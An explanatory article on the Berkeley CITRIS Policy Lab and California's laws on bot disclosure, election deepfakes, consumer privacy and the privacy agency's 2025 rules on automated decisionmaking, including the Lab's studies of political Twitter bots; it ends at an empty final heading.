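# The CITRIS Policy Lab and California's laws on bots, privacy and automated decisions

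## The Lab and its case for careful state legislation

The CITRIS Policy Lab is a program at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how technology policy should be made. It opened in 2018 and is now called CITRIS Tech Policy. According to its *About* page, the Lab's mission is to support research, education and "thought leadership" on how formal and informal regulation can promote innovation and increase its benefits to society.

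California has given such a program a good deal to study. In 2018 the state passed a law requiring some bots, or automated online accounts, to disclose that they are automated. It also passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) that year, which gives residents rights over the data that businesses hold on them. Legislators later introduced bills against algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system contributes to worse treatment or outcomes for people in a legally protected group. The Lab, its founding director and her co-authors have not been equally involved in all three areas, and they do not necessarily share one another's views.

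### The institute and its people

The Lab is part of CITRIS and the Banatao Institute, a research institute that brings together researchers from four University of California campuses (Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz) on subjects including water systems, robotics and health care. CITRIS is short for Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society. According to the CITRIS Policy Lab, its director and the deputy director of CITRIS guide the research agenda. They consult a board of faculty from the four campuses and a board of outside experts from universities, companies, government and nongovernmental groups. CITRIS's *People*, an older staff list, lists Jennifer Granholm, a former governor of Michigan, and computer scientists such as Hany Farid as members of the faculty board.

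Brandie Nonnecke became the first director in late 2018. According to Vo's University of California profile, she had moved from graphic design to a doctorate in mass communications and then a postdoctoral post at Berkeley. There she worked with Camille Crittenden, then deputy director of CITRIS. One of their early projects, the California Report Card of 2014, let residents grade the state government on issues such as health care and the cost of education. They developed it with the office of Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor, who later received many of California's technology bills for signature as governor. The older staff list names both women as co-founders of the Lab.

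Nonnecke has since left. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported in June 2025 that she had recently joined Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology governance nonprofit, as senior director of policy. That year the speaker of the State Assembly also appointed her to the board of the state's privacy agency, where she serves as an individual. CITRIS now lists Crittenden as director of CITRIS Tech Policy and executive director of the whole institute.

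Two of the program's research areas, computational propaganda and "responsible AI", relate closely to California's legislation. The first covers automated propaganda and harassment on social media, and the second covers fairness and accountability in automated systems. The CITRIS Policy Lab's *Research* page also includes broadband access, disaster risk, digital identity, health and the environment, so state law on bots and algorithms was only part of the work.

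### What the Lab produces, and what counts as a position

The Lab publishes journal articles, white papers, op-eds and reports. The early items CITRIS lists include two white papers on civil and political rights, one on digital identification and one on facial recognition, and a Microsoft-supported report on technology in public sector work. The Lab also runs the AI Policy Hub for graduate students with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and it offered two $1,000 fellowships in "human rights by design" with a group called Taraaz. CITRIS announced a series of workshops for autumn 2024 on explaining research to the public, guiding policymakers and engaging with legislative and regulatory processes.

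Nonnecke also went to Washington in February 2019 to introduce the Lab to members of Congress. She returned in November 2023, when she and other University of California researchers briefed the Senate Commerce Committee.

None of these is the same as a position on a bill. A journal article or white paper makes a general argument and may appear years before or after any bill on its subject. An op-ed can oppose a specific bill, but it represents only the views of the people who sign it. In a briefing, researchers give officials information and answer questions, often with no particular bill under discussion. Fellows receive funding or other support, but their conclusions are their own.

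An organization takes a formal position on a bill by writing to the committee considering it or by speaking for or against it at the hearing. Committee staff prepare an analysis of the bill, which sometimes identifies the major groups in support and opposition, according to the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*. An organization can go further and sponsor a bill. A sponsor is a legislator, private person or group that develops a measure and advocates its passage. These positions are on the public record, and anyone can check them using the bill's number.

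Vo writes that the Lab recruits experts from the four campuses "to help draft bills and participate in briefings" with the state legislature and Congress. That would be a more direct role than publishing. California's Office of Legislative Counsel drafts all bills and amendments, so outside experts presumably help by suggesting or criticizing language before the official drafters write it up. Such help could matter a great deal without leaving a trace. The claim is plausible, but Vo's profile is a friendly one from the university itself and names no bill, so it cannot link the Lab to any particular law.

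### How a California bill becomes law or dies

A member of the 80-seat Assembly or the 40-seat Senate introduces the bill, and the leadership of that house assigns it to one or more policy committees by subject. If too few committee members vote for it, the bill is "held in committee" and goes no further. A bill that would cost the state money must also pass the Appropriations Committee of each house, where many bills fail.

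Appropriations committees estimate what a bill would cost, and generally place bills above a fairly low threshold on the "suspense file" for more scrutiny. The California Budget & Policy Center gives the threshold as $150,000 in the Assembly and $50,000 to $150,000 in the Senate, depending on which state fund would pay. Twice a year, each committee goes through hundreds of these bills in a rapid hearing. Some advance, often with amendments, and the rest die for the year, typically without an explanation from the chairs. In KQED's *California Lawmakers Quietly Sideline Bills in Secretive Suspense Process*, a legislator could not say who was responsible for killing a bill: "You don't know in many cases." *Inside the Black Box of Appropriations*, by the cycling advocacy group CalBike, cites a count by the news organization CalMatters, which found that legislators voted down only 25 of the 2,043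 bills that never reached the governor in the 2023–24 session.

A bill that clears its committees goes to the floor, where most bills need a simple majority of 41 votes in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate. An author who lacks the votes or is still negotiating can avoid a defeat by moving the bill to the inactive file, which holds dormant bills that are ready for a floor vote, and can bring it back later. After passage, the bill repeats the whole process in the second house. If that house amends it, the first must agree to the changes.

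According to the California State Senate's flow chart, the governor then has 12 days to sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but this almost never happens. The public can see who stopped a vetoed bill, but not who stopped a bill that died on the suspense file. A bill's failure there does not prove that it was too expensive or that any one opponent's criticism persuaded the committee.

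### The argument of 2019

In 2019 the World Economic Forum published an opinion piece by Nonnecke, the Lab's director, and Jessica Cussins Newman, a research fellow at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. CITRIS publicized the piece in its own news, but only Nonnecke worked at the Lab, and the piece carries the Forum's usual note that the views are the author's alone.

Nonnecke and Cussins Newman begin *Here's how California is approaching the ethics of AI* by observing that California tends to legislate first. In May 2019, San Francisco banned city agencies and police from using facial recognition. Oakland adopted similar restrictions two months later, and a state bill on police body cameras was pending. The state had also passed the CCPA and the bot law and was acting against political deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic recordings.

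They then argue that such rules have effects outside California. The bot law covers bots that companies in other states and countries deploy to Californians, so those companies must either create a separate standard for California or "harmonize their strategies across jurisdictions". Congress was also considering bills on facial recognition, bots and deepfakes that resembled California's, and the CCPA had prompted work on a federal privacy law.

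The Lab argues that others who adopt California's laws also adopt their mistakes, and that "ill-conceived laws" will "cause more harm than good", especially when they shape federal and international rules. Its example is the bot law, which some commentators had already criticized as unclear. It writes that federal laws on the same model would "further erode accountability and public trust". The Lab still sees "an opportunity and obligation to lead" for California, provided that the state looks for the negative impacts of its laws before it is too late.

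The article does not adequately support the claim that an unclear law does harm, since such a law may have no effect. Showing harm would require evidence that the law displaces a better one, that people trust a protection that does not exist, or that honest companies bear costs while dishonest ones ignore the rule. The article says accountability and public trust are at risk but offers no case in which either declined. Another objection is that a state that goes first lets others see what went wrong, and a legislature that copies its law can correct it.

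### Companies or legislatures?

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, coined the term "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up* to describe how strict rules spread outward from California. In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, Josephson distinguishes two forms of the effect. In the de jure effect, other legislatures adopt California's standard as their own law. In the de facto effect, no other law changes, but companies follow California's rule everywhere because they find it cheaper than running two versions of a product.

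Car emissions are the standard example of copying. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to California's level and again let the state go further. In 1994 twelve eastern states asked to use the new California standards. Josephson's example for company behavior is Proposition 65, the 1986 ballot measure that requires warnings about chemicals linked to cancer or birth defects. Manufacturers could label only the goods bound for California, but labeling all of them is often simpler, so people across the country have read the warning.

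Nonnecke and Cussins Newman give more evidence for the route through legislatures than for the route through companies. Their claim about companies is an inference from incentives. They describe the choice that a bot operator faces but name no operator that changed its practice outside California, and they write that the laws will likely have global reach "if" Google, Facebook and OpenAI alter what they do. For legislatures, they name specific federal bills, but these were proposals and not enacted law. The article shows that the bills resemble California's, but not that their drafters took them from California.

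Whether the company route works depends on the law in question. Josephson takes five conditions from Anu Bradford's 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*, about the same phenomenon in the European Union:

- a market too large for companies to leave
- a regulator with the expertise and money to enforce the rule
- a preference for strict standards
- a target that cannot move out of reach
- a product that is costly to split into a local and a general version

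He then applies them to AI. He puts the chance of a de facto effect at about 80% for rules on models trained on Californians' personal data, because developers cannot separate that data from the rest of an enormous dataset. He puts it at about 20% for rules triggered by the amount of computing used in training, and about 80% for risk-based rules like those the European Union had proposed. These figures are one author's judgments, but they show how much the chance of an effect depends on what a law regulates.

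The conditions also narrow the 2019 warning. A law that is too strict or badly aimed could spread through companies because they would have to comply with it. But Nonnecke and Cussins Newman criticized the bot law as vague, and a law too vague to enforce probably would not spread this way, since it gives companies little reason to change anything even inside California. Their concern therefore applies almost entirely to other legislatures copying the law without fixing its text.

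### The threat from Washington

They also worried that Congress or the White House would stop California from legislating at all. In 2019 they saw signs of this in the effort to revoke California's power over car emissions and in moves to preempt the CCPA, or override it with federal law. They feared that even good state laws would become "unhelpfully politicized".

That forecast has held up well, although as of late 2026 Congress has passed no statute that generally preempts state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order affected California most, which had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and the Federal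 Trade Commission issued a proposed policy statement in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place state rules for those who use AI systems and laws of general application, so as currently worded it appears to spare much of what California has done or tried to do about automated decisions. An earlier draft went further, with a three-year ban on state regulation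 of AI model development, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws, much as California's stricter emissions rules have operated alongside the national standard. The question passes to a Democratic House in January 2027. Under a floor, someone would still have to decide whether a given state law is more protective than the federal one, which is hard when the state law's meaning is disputed.

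## The 2018 bot disclosure law

State Senator Robert Hertzberg wrote Senate Bill 1001, the law that Nonnecke and Cussins Newman used as their warning. Governor Jerry Brown signed it on September 28, 2018, and it took effect on July 1, 2019. At the time, no other state required bots to identify themselves. The law is about a page long, and most of the disputes about it concern a few phrases.

### What the law prohibits

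The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) prohibits using a bot to communicate with a person in California online with the intent to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Under the law, a bot is an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". The Legislature did not define "substantially all". It defined "person" to include corporations, so a company could argue that its automated posts are the result of a person, although that reading would defeat the law's purpose.

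In *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*, written for other trial lawyers and published by ABTL in early 2019, the lawyer Richard Schwartz finds two intent requirements in the law. The operator must intend to hide that the account is a bot, and must do so in order to deceive people for a commercial or electoral purpose. Schwartz gives the example of an automated account that relays California Highway Patrol alerts, whose operator could legally conceal the automation because the account sells nothing and seeks no votes. The law may be even narrower, because the deception must concern the content of the message. An undisclosed bot that posts only accurate statements could arguably campaign for a candidate legally.

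Operators who disclose that an account is a bot are not liable under SB 1001. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people who deal with the bot. Schwartz thinks a label in the account's name or biography would probably be enough. Such a label would not excuse fraud or false advertising under other laws.

SB 1001's ban applies to bots used "online", which includes public websites and apps of any size. The law defines an "online platform" as a public website or app with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States, but it uses that term only in a clause about who has no duties under the law. Schwartz and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group in San Francisco, however, read the law as limited to bots on such platforms.

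The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 1001* (2018) suggest how this happened. In the June 2018 draft, a bot was an account "on an online platform", and a platform could be any size. On August 24 legislators added the 10 million threshold to the definition of a platform, and they also rewrote the definition of a bot, dropping its reference to platforms. They may well have wanted to exempt small sites, but the threshold would have done so only if the definition of a bot had still referred to platforms.

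SB 1001 names no enforcer and sets no penalty. The best hint about who would enforce it is a committee's estimate that the state Department of Justice would spend "tens of thousands of dollars" on investigations and prosecutions. Schwartz doubts that courts would find a private right of action (a right for affected people to sue under the law itself), because nothing in the bill's history suggests that legislators intended one.

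Customers cheated by a sales bot could instead sue for fraud or under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that violate other statutes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), the attorney general, local prosecutors and people who have lost money or property can sue under that law. Voters have weaker options because, as Schwartz points out, they would struggle to show that they relied on a bot's message or how it harmed them.

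### Three accounts

Suppose a political consultant uses software to write every post on an account in the name of an invented Fresno nurse. The posts tell voters that the opposing candidate has withdrawn, which the consultant knows is false. This would be about as clear a violation of the law as possible. If the posts instead described the opponent's record accurately, the identity would still be false, but deception about the content would be much harder to prove.

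A retailer's chatbot creates no liability under SB 1001 if it introduces itself as a bot, whatever it sells. Disclosure also means the retailer doesn't have to settle two open questions: whether the law covers a shop's own website, and whether a chatbot counts as a bot if an employee takes over after a few automated exchanges, as in an example of Schwartz's.

A person who writes her own posts and schedules some of them is not using a bot. EFF gives scheduled tweets and vacation replies as examples of what the final definition leaves out. It is less certain whether she is using a bot if she adds software that likes and reposts hundreds of messages a day, because most of the account's actions are then automatic, although she still writes every original post. The definition refers to "actions or posts", and there is no rule for which of the two is decisive.

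### How the bill lost its platform duties

Hertzberg introduced SB 1001 in February 2018 as a placeholder bill about returning wine to sellers, and turned it into a bot bill in March. That version covered all deceptive bots, not only those used in sales or elections. It also required platforms with at least 50 million monthly visitors to let users report suspected bots, investigate each report, and decide whether to label or remove the account. Platforms had to respond promptly, with 72 hours as the standard, and send regular reports to the attorney general. In May legislators deleted the size threshold, extending these duties to every public website for a few weeks.

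EFF (2018) wrote to Hertzberg on May 21 asking him to withdraw the bill. It mainly argued that bots often carry the speech of real people, which the First Amendment protects. A general labelling rule, it said, would compel speech from poets, satirists and artists, some of whose work depends on the audience not knowing whether a human is behind it.

The letter was at least as critical of the reporting system. Platforms detect automation from signs such as internet addresses, mouse movements and typing rhythm. These signs can wrongly flag people who use privacy tools or who dictate their posts because of a disability. People could also report their political opponents as bots to silence them. EFF later added that a platform with 72 hours to act would have little reason to check carefully, since taking the account down would always satisfy the law. It also said that people who contested a decision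 might have to give up their anonymity.

On June 21 legislators removed the platform duties and limited the bill to bots used for certain purposes. The Assembly's analysis of the new text quoted EFF on poetry and satire and concluded that the narrower bill was more likely to survive in court. The Assembly passed the bill 64 to 14, and the Senate accepted the changes 32 to 7. Jay Obernolte, who now leads the effort in Congress to preempt some state AI laws, voted against the bill in two Assembly committees and for it on the floor.

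EFF called the result "a crucial victory" and said it had worked with Hertzberg's office on the amendments. The Senate's final analysis still listed EFF as an opponent, along with the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups. That list may have been out of date, because in the same document the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Kids Action, praises a reporting tool for users that legislators had deleted two months earlier. The timing of the deletion fits EFF's account of its influence, but the trade groups also objected to the burden on websites, so EFF cannot claim sole credit.

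### The 2019 criticism and the case for a narrow law

Nonnecke and Cussins Newman write that, according to "some commentators" they do not name, the law is unclear about what counts as a bot and about what the parties, "especially platforms", must do to identify malicious bots and limit their influence. They themselves conclude that this makes the law harder to implement and less effective, and they base their warning about federal copies of the law on that conclusion.

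The first complaint is sound, as the case of the automated reposts shows. The second is really an objection to what the law leaves out. The Legislature had written a detailed role for platforms, with a deadline, and then deleted it. That may have been a mistake, but it is fairly clear that SB 1001 does not require platforms to look for other people's bots.

EFF also expected other states to copy the law and welcomed that, so its disagreement with the 2019 article is about whether operators or platforms should be responsible for identifying bots. If only operators must disclose, the law relies on people who intend to deceive voters to label themselves, and they are the least likely to do so. EFF's post offers no solution to that problem. Making platforms find the bots would harm real people when the platforms make mistakes, which the article does not discuss. How serious that harm is depends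 on how reliably anyone can detect a bot, a problem the Lab faced in its own research.

### The Lab's studies of political bots

The Lab published two studies of Twitter before the 2018 midterm elections. In both, researchers collected tweets on a contested subject and mapped which accounts mentioned or retweeted each other. They then looked for accounts with high "betweenness centrality", which lie on many of the shortest paths between other accounts and so can influence what spreads. They ran these accounts through Botometer, an Indiana University tool that estimates, from 0 to 1, the likelihood that software controls an account entirely or in part. They treated accounts scoring 0.6 or more as bots. Trained readers then coded the tweets of the ten most central bots.

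The study of anti-migrant tweets was a joint project with Berkeley's Human Rights Center and journalism school. *Harass, Mislead, & Polarize* (Nonnecke, Perez de Acha et al., 2021) used 22 trending hashtags to collect 674,603 tweets from 146,460 accounts between October 22 and November 2, 2018, when a caravan of Central American migrants was crossing Mexico. The team also manually checked each account that Botometer flagged.

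The ten most influential bots sent 1,004 tweets, of which only 578 were unique. The researchers think the repetition was probably meant to make the views look more popular than they were. Of the unique tweets, 347 (60%) contained harassing language and 304 (53%) vilified Democrats. Another 23 claimed that Democrats and the financier George Soros were paying for the caravan, and users retweeted those more than 9,000 times. An earlier presentation of the project, UC Berkeley's *An Insight Into How Bots Spread Propaganda Against the Migrant Caravan*, classified only about 3% of the tweets as hate speech, using a definition that required incitement to violence or hate.

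All ten bots opposed immigration. This may reflect the sample as much as Twitter, since the hashtags included #invasion and #buildthewall, a problem the researchers acknowledge. The published results also cover only bots, so they cannot show that bots behaved worse than people. The wider project looked at other accounts too. In *Targeting the Caravan*, Di Franco Quinonez traces a video that one user presented as relevant to the caravan but that showed police turning water cannons on protesters in Venezuela in 2017. She does not identify the account as a bot.

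The other study, *Women's Reproductive Rights* (Nonnecke, Martin del Campo and colleagues, 2019), concerned abortion. It used more than 1.7 million tweets from 463,261 accounts, collected between August 27 and September 7, 2018, around the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. Botometer flagged 137 of the 836 most central accounts as bots. The top ten bots were evenly split between the two sides of the debate and sent 872 tweets, of which 103 were harassing and 181 politically divisive.

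The researchers conclude that pro-life bots were more likely to harass and pro-choice bots more likely to spread divisiveness, but their counts support only the claim about harassment. The five pro-choice bots sent more divisive tweets, 142 against 39, but they also sent five times as many tweets overall. About 20% of their tweets were divisive, compared with 27% for the pro-life bots. Harassment made up 7% of the pro-choice bots' tweets and 38% of the pro-life bots' tweets.

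Both papers warn that Botometer can mistake people for bots and bots for people. The later one adds that some of its ten "bots" could be real people who feel strongly about immigration and post often. This supports EFF's worry about wrongful labels. Researchers who checked accounts by hand could not be sure about these ten, and a platform with three days to answer each complaint would presumably do worse. The same paper still recommends that Twitter label automated and partly automated accounts and explain how it identified them. That would place the duty on the platform, as the 2018 bill originally did.

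### Would the law have reached these accounts?

SB 1001 was not yet in force in 2018, and many of the accounts might have fallen outside it anyway. The law covers only accounts that are wholly or almost wholly automated, while the researchers also count partly automated accounts as political bots, including those where a person writes the posts and software does the liking. A Botometer score does not show whether the law would cover an account, because it measures how likely it is that software is involved, not how much of the activity is automated.

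The purpose requirement would have excluded more. Some anti-migrant bots were plainly trying to influence an election, since they told people to vote a straight Republican ticket. But most of the pro-choice bots' tweets that mentioned members of Congress told constituents how to contact their representatives about Kavanaugh's confirmation, which was not an election. A prosecutor would also have had to find the operators and prove that they were knowingly deceiving people, which would have ruled out anyone who sincerely believed the story about Soros.

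Disclosure would have helped most against false popularity, because readers could have discounted many labelled bots repeating each other. It would have done little about harassment, because labelled bots could still have posted insults.

### The election deepfake law

Nonnecke made a similar criticism of Assembly Bill 730, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2019 after a doctored video made Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, appear drunk. According to Courthouse News' *California Gov. Newsom Signs Deepfake Bill Into Law* (2019), the law bans the distribution of deepfakes within 60 days of an election unless they are labeled as manipulated. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2655*, an analysis of a later bill, adds that the ban applies only to distributors who act with "actual malice", which in law means knowing that the material is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility.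 They must also intend to damage a candidate's reputation or deceive voters.

Nonnecke said on a podcast that AB 730 had too many loopholes for malicious actors and put too little responsibility on platforms, according to CITRIS's summary in *California's Anti-Deepfake Law*. The summary includes no examples of the loopholes, but the 60-day window is a likely one. The Pelosi video would have fallen outside it, since she did not appear on a ballot until March 2020.

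California later tried the remedy she favored. AB 2655, passed in 2024, required large platforms to deal with deceptive election content. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with federal rules for online platforms, and did not decide the free speech questions. Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate, Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace* reports that the state appealed. The ruling suggests that the platform duties in the first version of SB 1001 could have conflicted with the same federal rules, so asking more of platforms is legally as well as practically difficult.

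### From bots to chatbots

SB 1001 has led to no publicly known enforcement action in the more than seven years since it took effect, so no court has settled what "substantially all" means or whether the size threshold matters. The law may still have led some businesses to label their chatbots as a precaution.

Assembly Bill 410, which Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced in 2025, would have removed most of the difficulties. It would have dropped the requirements about intent, sales and elections. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure it disclosed that it was a bot at first contact, answered truthfully when someone asked, and did not try to mislead people about what it was. The bill covered only bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. The attorney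 general and local prosecutors would have enforced it, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025). The bill would still not have covered partly automated accounts under human supervision, like some of those the Lab studied.

EFF objected again that a rule covering all bots, including harmless ones, violates the First Amendment. The committee replied that the technology had changed. A programmer who writes a bot's answers in advance is speaking through it, but nobody chooses the individual sentences that a generative AI system produces, so the link to protected human speech is weaker. The committee conceded that some people shape a system's output closely enough for it to count as their own expression. Its summary of SB 1001 mistakenly gives the definition of a bot from the June 2018 draft instead of the enacted one.

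The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2. The Senate Appropriations Committee then put it on the suspense file and held it there on August 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). In *AB 410* (2025), the committee's staff had warned of "potentially significant costs" to the courts from the new civil penalty. The committee may have had other reasons for holding the bill, but its enforcement clause exposed it to a cost objection that SB 1001, which has no such clause, largely avoided. AB 410 was still on hold in mid-2026, and the two-year session has since ended.

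Newsom signed a narrower bill, Senate Bill 243, in October 2025. It regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that simulate a social relationship with the user. If a reasonable person could believe that the chatbot is human, its operator must state clearly that it is not. The operator must also give users it knows are minors a reminder at least every three hours. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors. Common Sense Media and other child safety groups withdrew their support after legislators weakened the bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*.

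Unlike SB 1001, the new law lets people who suffer an injury sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. It also does not require proof that the operator meant to deceive anyone. But it does not apply to customer service bots or to automated political accounts on social media, so SB 1001 remains the state's main bot disclosure law for the kind of account the Lab studied.

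## Consumer privacy law and the rules on automated decisions

The Legislature passed the CCPA in the same year as SB 1001, but it named the attorney general to enforce the privacy law. In 2020 voters created a second enforcer, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). The agency's board later wrote the state's rules on automated decisions by businesses, and Nonnecke served on the board for part of that work.

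### From data to decisions

The CCPA took effect in January 2020. It lets California residents ask a business what data it holds on them, have the data deleted and stop the business from selling it. The law applies to companies that earn more than about $26 million a year, trade in the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or get at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Residents can sue only over data breaches, so the state has to enforce the rest of the law.

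In their 2019 article, Nonnecke and Cussins Newman credited the law with prompting federal work on privacy and called it particularly relevant to "data-dependent fields like AI". They developed neither point and named no federal privacy bill. The link to AI was fairly weak at the time. Rights to delete data and to stop its sale can reduce what a company feeds into a model, but they do little to limit how the company uses the data it keeps. A business could honor every request under the 2018 law and still let software turn down a job applicant without telling her.

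The California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which voters approved as Proposition 24 in November 2020, began to fill that gap. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer who had also led the campaign behind the CCPA, wrote and sponsored the measure. It gave residents the right to correct their data, to limit the use of sensitive information such as health records, and to opt out of having their data shared for advertising that follows them across different companies' sites. It also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, under a five-member board, according to the agency's *About CalPrivacy*.

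One clause of the CPRA directs the agency to write rules on people's rights to opt out of a business's use of "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT) and to get information about it. The law does not define ADMT. Mactaggart, a board member, told his colleagues in April 2025 that the language came from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. He and his co-drafters left out "solely" because a company could have escaped the rule by having an employee click a button, but by 2025 he wished they had kept it. Without it, the board had to decide how much a human could contribute to a decision before the rules no longer applied.

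### Nonnecke's seat

Robert Rivas, the Assembly speaker, appointed Nonnecke to the state privacy agency's board. In CITRIS's *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*, she said she looked forward to working on "complex privacy issues arising from emerging technologies". She was a member by April 4, 2025, and a California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) transcript still lists her as one on September 26. Rivas appointed Nicole Ozer, a former American Civil Liberties Union lawyer, in December 2025, and Smalley reports in *California privacy agency appoints surveillance expert to board* that Ozer replaced Nonnecke.

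Board members vote as individuals, so nothing Nonnecke did on the board represents a position of the Lab. She had also left the Lab by the final vote in July 2025.

She had a smaller part in the rules than her seat on the board might suggest. The board agreed to most of the major cuts on April 4, and page 13 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's (2025) transcript of that day lists her as the only absent member. She attended the next two meetings on the rules, on May 1 and July 24. Her attendance does not show which changes she favored, so it would be wrong to credit or blame her for narrowing the rules.

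### The draft

The agency published its draft rules in November 2024, in a package that also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. The draft defined ADMT to include technology that replaces human decisionmaking or "substantially facilitates" it. A business had duties only if it put the technology to one of three uses:

- making a "significant decision" about a person, such as whether to offer a job, a loan or housing
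- "extensive profiling", which meant profiling people at work or school, in public places or for behavioral advertising
- training certain automated systems on personal data

For the first two uses, a business had to notify people beforehand, let them opt out, and explain how the system worked if they asked. For training, it had to provide only the notice and the opt-out.

The agency received 630 submissions. About 430 came from consumers in a letter-writing campaign that supported the draft, about 165 from industry groups and 13 from civil society organizations. Jennifer Urban, the board's chair and a Berkeley law professor, pointed out that these numbers are a poor measure of opinion. One submission represented 56 labor and consumer groups.

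### What the board cut

On April 4 staff offered the board three ways to redefine ADMT. The broadest covered even technology that only assists a human decision, as civil society groups wanted. The narrowest covered only significant decisions made by software without human oversight, which many businesses preferred. The four members present chose the middle option, which drew on the GDPR and Colorado's privacy rules. It covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking, so it no longer covers tools that only facilitate a decision.

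This was the board's most important choice, because every duty in the ADMT rules depends on the definition. Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, said that having a qualified human involved "gets you out of this entire regulatory scheme". Urban supported the option but warned against token review. As an example of involvement she did not consider meaningful, she described a doctor at a health insurer who had signed off on 60,000 claim denials in a month, ticking boxes as an automated system queued them.

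The board also removed insurance, criminal justice and "essential goods or services" from the list of significant decisions. It deleted the words "access to" so that the rules would cover providing or denying a service, but not everything that leads up to it. Mactaggart had asked whether a shopper who never sees an advertisement for a grocery coupon has lost access to groceries. Urban thought he was misreading how the draft worked, but staff agreed to make clear that advertising is not a significant decision.

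The assignment of work was harder. Mactaggart cited a company's estimate that Californians receive 660 million work assignments a year, most of them presumably as small as a food delivery. Urban was more concerned about drivers who are dropped by a platform without notice and never learn what information it used. The board asked staff to look at permanent employees and gig workers separately.

The provision on behavioral advertising was dropped entirely. The draft would have let customers opt out when a shop used their purchases to choose which of its own advertisements to show them. Consumer groups supported this, while small businesses said it would stop them from reaching their own customers. Mactaggart apologized for once voting for the provision, saying he had confused this kind of advertising with the kind that tracks people across different companies' sites. Californians can still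 opt out of cross-site advertising under the CPRA.

The draft's training rule applied to any system "capable of" certain uses, but the board limited it to uses that a business plans, carries out or permits. Jeffrey Worthe, another member, argued that the police cannot ticket someone for owning a fast car. The board also removed a separate requirement to assess the risks of training artificial intelligence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the changes still needed approval at the next meeting.

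On May 1, staff returned with revised text that took account of both the public comments and the board's instructions, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. All five members were present (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025, p. 10). After another round of public comment, the board met on July 24 and voted unanimously to adopt the rules. Nonnecke answered the roll call at that meeting (California Privacy Protection Agency, July transcript, 2025, p. 7), so she presumably voted for them. By then the board had also dropped profiling and training from the ADMT rules, which now covered only significant decisions.

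### The final rules

The National Law Review reports that the board sent the rules to the state's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews new regulations. The office approved them in September 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the ADMT requirements.

The final definition of ADMT is technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decisionmaking. Technology substantially replaces a human when a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must meet three conditions:

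- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

Significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or contracting opportunities, pay or health care.

A business that uses ADMT for such a decision must first give people a notice that explains its purpose, how it works and what rights they have. It must let them opt out. If they ask, it must also explain the logic behind the output and how it used that output in their case, though it can protect trade secrets in doing so.

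A business need not let people opt out if they can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. It also need not offer an opt-out for some tools used in hiring, school admissions, assigning work and setting pay, provided that the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The notice and the right to an explanation still apply.

The business must also carry out a risk assessment, which weighs the benefits of using the data against the risks to people's privacy. The draft would have required the business to send the agency a shortened version of each assessment every year. The board replaced this with a brief report on the number of assessments and the kinds of data they covered, plus an executive's sworn statement. The agency and the attorney general can still demand the full assessments.

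Existing users of ADMT have until 2027 to comply, so the rules have not really been tested in enforcement. The California Privacy Protection Agency has been active in other areas. In early 2026, its *Assembly Speaker's Office Appoints Nicole Ozer to the CPPA Board* (2026) appeared alongside news of penalties for data brokers, including a marketing firm that sold lists of people with serious health conditions.

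### A lender's scoring model

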